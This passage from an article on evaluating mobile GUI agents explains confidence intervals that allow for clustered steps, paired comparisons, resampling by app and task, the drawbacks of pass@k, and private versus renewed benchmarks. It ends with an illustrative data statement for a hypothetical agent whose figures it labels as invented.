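AndroidControl's full test has 8,444 steps and about 5.5 per episode. If *ρ* is 0.2, the factor is 1 + 4.5 × 0.2 = 1.9, and the 8,444 steps carry as much information as about 4,400 independent ones. At 70% accuracy, the interval changes with *ρ* as follows:

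| Assumed correlation within an episode | Variance factor | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | ±0.98 points |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | ±1.35 points |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | ±1.76 points |

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and a team with its own step-by-step results can estimate the clustered standard error directly instead. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such calculations that takes a table of individual results.

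Smaller tests are much less precise. *ScaleTrack* (2025) scored AndroidControl on 800 randomly sampled steps, which gives a margin of about ±3.3 points at 70% under the same assumption. For AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the margin is ±8.9 points at 60% success, without accounting for tasks that share an app.

The usual formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the formula for large samples, in tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For 116 successes in 116 tasks, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval, an alternative for proportions, runs from 96.8% to 100%. The two methods nearly agree at 60% success, so using the Wilson interval matters most for the very high scores now common on AndroidWorld.

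When two agents are tested on the same items, Miller recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each item, because the same items tend to be hard for both. If two agents score around 70% on AndroidControl and their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference is about ±1.35 points, compared with ±1.9 if the analyst treats the two sets of scores as independent. Developers therefore need to publish results for each item as well as averages.

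*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* reports that its method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's step accuracy on GUI-Odyssey from 52.07% to 52.13%. The test has 1,598 steps, so this is a net gain of one correct step. The other agent tested on GUI-Odyssey gained 16. The paper describes both results as improvements, but a one-step gain is no evidence that the method helps on GUI-Odyssey.

Clustering may also explain an apparent conflict in Favreau and colleagues' results. The 95% interval for their 7.1-point gain on MobileMiniWoB++ is −0.5 to +14.7, which includes zero, but a significance test on the same comparison gives *p* = 0.035. The test probably treats two runs of the same task as separate evidence, whereas the interval comes from resampling tasks as well as runs.

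None of these intervals covers variation between training runs, which only repeated training can measure.

### Repeated attempts at varied tasks

D'Oro and colleagues pair their app-by-app averaging with an interval that follows the structure of a live benchmark. An analyst repeatedly resamples, with replacement, the task templates in each app, then the versions of each task, then the attempts at each version. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting averages.

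In their simulation, resampling only the attempts gave "95%" intervals that contained the true value 17% of the time. Resampling the task versions as well raised this to 56%, and also resampling the templates raised it to 95%. The method keeps the list of apps fixed, so the interval applies only to performance on those apps. A claim about apps in general, such as Heron's, would also have to account for the choice of apps.

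They also advise against pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in *k* attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. This measure suits code generation, where a user can discard failed programs, but on a phone, a failed attempt may already have sent a message to the wrong person. D'Oro and colleagues prove that on a benchmark with fixed starting states and no randomness, pass@k equals the expected score of their blind replay script.

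Favreau and colleagues report three measures for their final agent:

| Measure over three runs | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|
| Solved at least once (pass@3) | 100.0% |
| Average success | 98.0% |
| Solved every time | 94.0% |

Their comparison table lists the 100.0% beside other systems' published success rates, most of which come from a single trial. The 98.0% is the fairer figure to compare with those rates, and the 94.0% is a better guide to reliability for users.

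D'Oro and colleagues recommend that a benchmark use realistic apps in an isolated environment and check success by inspecting the app's internal data. Software should confirm beforehand that each task is possible and not already complete. The benchmark should also vary several features independently, as their own does. Theirs has 387 task templates, so 20 attempts at each make 7,740 per model, which they estimate would take a few hours with many emulators running in parallel.

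### Private, new and renewed tests

Anyone can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident. A private test prevents this while it stays private, but outsiders can't correct its labels, try another click rule or re-run an agent. Other teams found AndroidControl's faulty labels because they could inspect them. A test is also hard to keep private when the agent runs on a company's servers, because every evaluation sends the test screens and goals to that company.

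Newly written tasks offer some of the same protection without secrecy. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, rewrites real code changes and business situations as informal requests, and the whole suite is public so that others can audit it. The rewriting keeps the exact requests out of earlier training data, but a model may still have seen the original code change, which contains a solution. Models trained after the release may have seen the requests too.

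Regular renewal deals with that problem but makes scores from different editions hard to compare. If agents score 70% in spring and 66% in autumn, the autumn tasks may be harder. Running a few unchanged agents on both editions would show how much the difficulty had changed. This works only while those agents remain available, which is easier to ensure for agents with downloadable weights than for those that depend on a commercial service.

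A renewed test needn't be large. Estimating a score of 70% to within ±3 points takes about 1,700 steps, or 310 episodes, with the same clustering as before. Li and colleagues collected 15,283 episodes in a year, so 310 would take about a week at that pace. Apps that rely on live services take extra work, because their screens and contents change and some tasks become impossible.

A reasonable compromise is to use a fixed public test for repeatable comparisons and a smaller private test that its owners replace regularly. When they retire an edition of the private test, they can publish it with the individual results so others can check the labels and scoring. An agent that does well only on the public test would be worth checking for training-data overlap, although the private test could also be harder.

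### A data statement for Heron-8B

Heron's developers have now followed the procedure. Apart from the sizes of the public datasets, the figures in this statement are invented.

| Stage | Sources and portions | Exclusions and disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3-VL-8B | Full training data undisclosed |
| SFT | 13,000 of the 13,604 episodes in AndroidControl's official training split | 604 episodes in 40 apps set aside for validation |
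| Reward model | 20,000 steps from the same 13,000 episodes | No validation or test episodes |
| RL on stored steps | 2,700 of AMEX's 3,046 recorded tasks | No AndroidControl episodes; no AMEX tasks in the 40 validation apps or AndroidControl's 64 unseen apps |
| Choice of checkpoint, prompt and reward weights | The 604 validation episodes | 12 versions compared; no test scores consulted |
| Final test | AndroidControl's official in-domain and app-unseen sets, high-level instructions | Five in-domain episodes that recur in the unseen sets removed; one run after the developers froze the agent |

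The developers publish the list of episode identifiers, the matching rule and the result for every step. They report the two test sets separately, with intervals that allow for steps from the same episode:

| Test set | Episodes | Steps | Step accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 716 | 3,858 | 74.0% | 72.1–75.9% |
| App-unseen | 631 | 3,475 | 65.0% | 62.8–67.2% |

It would be misleading to write that Heron "generalises to AndroidControl without training on it", even though the RL stage used no AndroidControl episodes. SFT and the reward model both did. The developers may truthfully write:

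> After supervised fine-tuning on AndroidControl's training episodes and reinforcement learning on AMEX, Heron-8B matched the recorded action on 65.0% (95% interval 62.8–67.2%) of AndroidControl test steps in apps absent from all our training data. Most of these test episodes also involve new tasks and app categories. We do not know which apps the base model had seen.
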